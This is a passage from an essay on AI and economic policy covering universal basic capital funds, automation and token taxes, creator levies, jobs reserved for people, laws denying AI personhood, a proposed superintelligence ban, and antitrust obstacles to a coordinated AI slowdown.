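Owners who are free to sell their land can lose it, as many Native Americans did. Under the General Allotment Act of 1887, the US government divided many reservations into individual plots, often 160 acres for each head of a family. Owners could not sell for 25 years, but from 1906 officials could lift the ban early. Once the ban ended, the land became taxable, and many owners lost it through sales, debts or unpaid taxes. By 1934, Native Americans had lost about 27 million acres this way, two thirds of the land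 allotted to individuals.

In the same period, total Native land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Sales by individual owners account for only about 30 percent of that loss. Most of the rest was land that the government declared "surplus" and opened to settlers, and a ban on private sales would not have prevented that loss.

Russia's privatisation vouchers lost their value to ordinary people much faster. In October 1992 the government began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. People could exchange it for shares in state companies, put it in an investment fund or sell it. The market price ranged from about $4 to $20, and even at $20 all 148 million vouchers were worth only about $3 billion. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply because inflation had wiped out their savings and few could judge what a factory was worth.

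Banning the sale of vouchers would probably not have given Russians control either. The rules let managers and workers take a majority of the shares in their own companies, and in 1995 insiders acquired several of the most valuable oil and metal companies through rigged auctions. Czechoslovakia banned the sale of its vouchers, but in the first round people entrusted about 70 percent of their voucher points to investment funds, and some fund managers looted the companies they controlled.

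A ban on selling shares has kept outsiders from buying Alaska Native regional corporations. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by giving 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations, whose shares went to about 80,000 people. Most received 100 shares in a regional corporation and could not sell them until 1991. As that date approached, many feared that outsiders would get the land by buying the companies. In 1987 Congress extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders vote to end it, and no regional corporation's shareholders have done so.

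The ban did not make the corporations profitable. The economist Steve Colt calculated that the regional corporations lost about $380 million on their businesses between 1974 and 1993, which was most of the cash they started with. But several are now among Alaska's largest companies. The regional corporations must share 70 percent of their timber and mineral revenue with one another, so people whose region has no oil or mine still benefit.

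Both the allotment law and the Alaska settlement began with a temporary ban on sale. Federal officials could lift the ban on individual plots, while in Alaska the shareholders now decide whether to lift it. Universal basic capital would be safer if lifting such a ban required the owners' collective consent, though a hostile legislature could still change the law.

### When owners can't get out

Bans on sale can also leave poor people with property they can't use. Native American plots still under federal restrictions in 1934 stayed restricted indefinitely, and their ownership was split among more and more heirs. In 1987 the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners. It was worth $8,000 and earned $1,080 a year, but cost the government an estimated $17,560 a year to administer. A third of the owners received less than five cents a year each.

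Shares in a large fund are easier to divide than a field, but someone who needs $50,000 for an operation or a business still couldn't use them to raise it. Social Security pensions have the same drawback, since recipients can't sell their future payments or borrow against them. People accept this partly because the pension arrives every month. The drawback therefore matters less for a fund that pays $9,000 a year than for one that pays $135.

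Shared ownership also needs rules for heirs and newcomers. Alaska Natives born after the 1971 settlement generally got shares only by inheritance or gift, or if shareholders voted to issue new ones. A fund could avoid this by giving every citizen one share at birth and cancelling it at death. Each generation would then start with an equal claim, and no family could accumulate shares or split them into worthless fractions.

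### Power in the state, and people outside it

Sanders's bill would give the fund's voting shares to a seven-member commission. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners could use half the votes in every large AI company to block decisions they considered harmful. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* warns of their "sweeping influence" beyond the AI industry.

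The objection is serious because a president who controlled the commission could direct the companies as well as regulate them. Oil governments also seem to do the most harm to democracy when they receive the profits directly, and the fund would bring the state closer to that arrangement. The bill could reduce both dangers by paying the dividends straight to citizens and letting them choose among ten funds, each with 5 percent of the votes. But ten small funds would find it harder to overrule a company's managers.

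People outside the United States would get nothing from Sanders's fund. If its $350 billion a year were divided among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43. Other countries may need the money more. In an interview with the research group Forethought, Trammell discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones after full automation. Cheap labor has long attracted foreign factories to poor countries, but it would attract far fewer if robots did the work.

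A country without AI companies can buy shares in foreign ones. Norway's fund invests only abroad and holds about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, but Norway had oil money to invest. To pay each citizen $100 a year at a 5 percent return, a fund needs $2,000 per person, which is more than a year's income per head in many of the poorest countries. Their citizens would need to receive a share of foreign AI profits without buying it, but they can't vote in the countries that could tax those profits.

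## Could rules limit competition between people and AI?

Shared ownership would pay people after AI has taken over their work. Legislatures could also act earlier, by taxing automation, reserving some roles for people, or slowing the development of AI itself. Such rules would change which kinds of competition are lawful or how much they cost, as Parliament did when it outlawed cartels like the one that shut out the Mogul company.

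### What counts as an automated task?

The automation tax that would correct the behavior of the ten competing firms came to $21,600 a year for a $60,000 job. To collect it, a tax office must decide when a firm has automated something. An agency that dismisses 90 of its 100 translators and has the other ten correct AI drafts has clearly automated 90 jobs. But if the agency keeps all 100 and uses AI to translate ten times as many pages, it dismisses nobody, and the people who lose work are at other agencies. A new rival with five employees has no translators to dismiss. A tax on dismissals would miss both firms. A tax on all AI use would cover them, but it would also cover a translator who uses AI to check spelling.

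Robots are easier to tax than software because an inspector can count the machines in a factory, while one program can do parts of many jobs and a firm can rent it from another country. Even so, governments have hardly tried to tax robots. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in 2017. That year South Korea only reduced a tax credit for companies that bought automation equipment, though newspapers called it the world's first robot tax.

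Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax offices could estimate automation from payroll and purchasing records. The estimate need not be exact, because in their model the lost profit grows with the square of the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly. A tax half the correct size would cut automation among the ten firms from 56 to 38 percent, halving the gap to the ideal 20 percent. That would remove three quarters of the lost profit, as would a tax 50 percent too high.

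In August, three U.S. House Democrats proposed taxing AI services instead, through the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens (units of text) they sell or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. The money would create jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

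Token taxes are practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers, as an article in The American Prospect points out. But the proposed rates are far too low to change many decisions. If a $1,000-a-year AI service replaces an employed translator who earns $60,000, the relevant sums are:

| Tax | Amount per year |
| --- | --- |
| The bill's starting rate, 3 percent of the AI service's revenue | $30 |
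| A 10 percent tax on the AI service | $100 |
| Payroll taxes that the employer no longer pays for the translator | $4,590 |
| Automation tax from the ten-firm model | $21,600 |

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, argues that the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax break companies get when they automate. At the starting rate, it would offset less than 1 percent of the translator's payroll taxes. Offsetting all of them would require a 459 percent tax, and a hospital that used AI to help its doctors would pay the same rate. The economist Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, wants a token tax that starts low and rises with experience. Such a tax could raise useful revenue long before it protected any jobs.

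If competition keeps AI prices close to cost, customers will pay most of the tax. They could avoid it by buying from foreign providers, whose sales Rajan says are harder to track, or by running a freely available "open-weight" model on their own computers. Under the House bill, a company that runs its own model owes the tax only if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, so the tax office would again have to decide what counts as automation.

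*A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (Santens, 2026) would let companies avoid an automation tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, payments to displaced workers, or lower prices. The lower-price option would exempt the AI service that replaced the translator, because it passed all the savings on to its clients.

### A levy for creators

Many European countries charge a small levy on devices that people use to copy music and films at home. Germany began with tape recorders in 1965 because nobody could police home taping. Manufacturers and importers pay the levy and pass it on in their prices. Organisations called collecting societies then divide the money among creators, who don't have to prove that anyone copied their work.

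Governments could charge AI services in the same way. The copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed a levy on generative AI in 2023. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed letting companies train on any work they had lawfully accessed, provided they paid a share of their revenue. Unlike a claim based on market dilution, a levy requires no lawsuit. It could also pay translators who had signed away their copyright, if the law included them.

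Suppose AI services that compete with creators have sales of $10 billion a year. A 5 percent levy would raise $500 million, or $1,000 for each of 500,000 creators. If each had lost $20,000 a year, like the novelist, full compensation would take the entire $10 billion.

A levy can also miss new technology. A 1992 US law imposed a levy on digital audio recorders but not on computers, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the law did not apply to an early MP3 player. People were soon copying most of their music on devices that the levy did not cover. An AI levy would also have to deal with people who use AI to produce works and then claim a creator's share. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than $10 million in streaming royalties by having bots play AI-generated songs.

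### Work that only people may do

Licensing laws already reserve some work for people. In August 2025, Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling. The ban hurts patients who can't afford a human therapist. A company might avoid it by calling its chatbot a wellness companion, and people can still describe their problems to a general-purpose chatbot.

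Other rules require a person to make the final decision. China's Supreme People's Court declared in 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide cases in their place, however advanced it becomes. Since 2025, California has required health insurers to have a doctor or other qualified health professional make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

The person in a reserved role may do very little, however. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. (Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine tests.) If the law had required ten minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed 50,000 hours of work, or about 150 full-time doctors in those two months. A rule that reserves a role for people therefore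 needs to require a minimum amount of human work as well as a human signature.

Unions can also reserve work by contract. After a three-day strike in October 2024, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won a contract that runs until 2030 and raises wages by 62 percent. It bans fully automated equipment and requires ports to add workers when they install semi-automated cranes. Importers and their customers pay for these rules unless the cargo goes through ports outside the contract. In 1960, by contrast, West Coast employers paid the dockworkers' union to give up its restrictions.

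Screenwriters and actors won less complete protection after their 2023 strikes. Under the writers' contract, a studio could not credit AI as a writer or force a writer to use it. If a studio gave a writer an AI draft to improve, it could not pay or credit the writer less by treating the draft as an earlier writer's work. The actors' contract required consent and payment for digital replicas of real actors. But a studio only had to notify the union and bargain if it wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of an actor. Both contracts ran only until mid-2026, so the unions had to negotiate again when much better AI was on the market. Neither contract bound companies that had not signed it.

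### AI that may not own anything

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also prohibit AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. Such laws could keep AI systems from building up fast-growing fortunes that might gradually come to include most of the world's wealth. The laws do little harm today, because no AI system legally owns anything. They could do much more harm later if Salib and Goldstein are right that owning property would give AI systems a reason to keep the peace.

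These laws do not limit competition from AI, since people own the companies that sell AI. The laws may also be easy to avoid. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a US limited liability company, write an operating agreement that makes the company follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. A simpler method is to find a human owner who always does what the AI recommends. To stop this, a legislature would have to regulate who controls companies as well as who owns them.

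### Banning superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill to stop the most capable AI. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which would cover AGI as well as anything beyond it. The definition also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

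A ban on superintelligent AI would cost AI companies and their investors the most money, and everyone else would miss or wait longer for discoveries such systems might have made. Developers might move abroad, or combine several narrower systems that each stayed within the law. The ban would protect people whose work only much more general AI could do, but it would not bring back translators' clients, because AI can replace translators without being superintelligent.

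*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### When holding back is illegal

AI companies could slow down without waiting for Congress, but each risks falling behind if it does so alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a July statement in which employees of these companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The statement referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). The ten firms had the same problem with automation, and the obvious solution is an agreement among the AI companies.

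An agreement among AI companies to slow down may break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to compete less. On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said publicly that day that they agreed. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

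The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies made an agreement and did not merely express similar opinions in public. If they can, good intentions may be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled on a case about an engineers' association that banned its members from bidding against each other on price because it said cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe and said that such arguments belonged in Congress.

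Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill. The Trump administration has been hostile, judging by the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that already lead the market could profit from an agreement that preserved their lead.

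In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether such cooperation needs special protection, is already legal or requires clearer guidance from regulators. The lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). That is plausible for sharing test results, but much less so for agreeing to delay new products. Guidance from regulators would not bind the courts or stop customers from suing. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid this problem, because companies obeying it would not be making an agreement with each other.

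Employers who want to limit automation have the same problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that firms could lawfully agree to cap it, which the engineers' case makes doubtful. But antitrust law generally allows employers to bargain jointly with a union. The East Coast port contract is an agreement among competing employers to limit automation, and it is lawful largely because they negotiated it with the dockworkers' union. If AI weakens unions, firms may also lose their best legal way to agree on limits to automation.

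### Higher prices and protected insiders

All these rules make some things more expensive. If a law reserved translation for people, a translator's clients would pay $60,000 a year, which is $59,000 more than they would pay for AI. If the translator could otherwise earn $40,000 in another job, the law would cost clients $59,000 to make the translator $20,000 better off. If no other job existed, the same $59,000 would preserve the translator's whole income. But if clients instead paid that $59,000 in tax and the government gave it to the translator, the translator would have almost the same income without having to work.

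Protection has also often served people who were already established. Dentists controlled North Carolina's dental licensing board, which sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists, many of whom charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state did not actively supervise it. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that licensed American workers earned about 15 percent more than similar workers without a licence. Young people trying to enter a profession, who seem to be losing the most to AI so far, get none of this premium until they are licensed.

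A reserved role can last a long time if it costs each customer little. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own gasoline since 1949. Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated in 2000 that such bans added three to five cents to the price of a gallon, or at most 75 cents for a 15-gallon tank. Many more customers would oppose a ban that cost each of them $59,000.

The price objection is weakest for judges, soldiers and election officials. The public wants people in these jobs partly so that somebody can refuse an unlawful order, and a basic income can't replace that. But these jobs are a small part of the workforce, so reserving them for people would do little for most people's incomes.

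### Countries that do not hold back

A country that restrains AI may fall behind one that doesn't. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 3 percent a year while the other grows 10 percent, the slower one will be about half the size of the other after ten years. The faster country could also gain a military advantage, which would matter more to many governments than the lost income.

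One reply is to apply the rules at the border. The European Union already charges value-added tax on digital services that foreign companies sell to European consumers, and a tax on AI tokens could work the same way. Taxing the AI that foreign firms use to make their exports would be much harder. The EU has begun to charge importers of steel and cement for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories emit, but the displacement of workers has no standard unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide. Domestic exporters would still be at a disadvantage abroad unless the government refunded the tax on what they sold there.

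Countries could also agree to limit AI together. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a slowdown only if global peers agreed to it and there were a way to enforce it. Sanders and Casar would pursue international agreements and use export controls in the meantime. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined, but those chemicals had affordable substitutes. The global minimum tax on companies is less encouraging. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15 percent rate in 2021, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main rules after US pressure.

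A treaty on superintelligence might be easier to enforce than one on automation, because training the largest models takes huge data centers and advanced chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count chips and monitor electricity use, but they could not check every office in the world for automation software, such as a program that translates contracts.

Some services have to be supplied locally, so a country can protect them without other countries' agreement. A Boston hospital can't move its nurses' work to Singapore, and a foreign AI can't sentence a defendant in Ohio unless Ohio allows it. Foreign competition could still affect these jobs indirectly, by shrinking the tax revenue that pays for them. Translators don't have this protection, since a client can send a document abroad and get a translation back in seconds.
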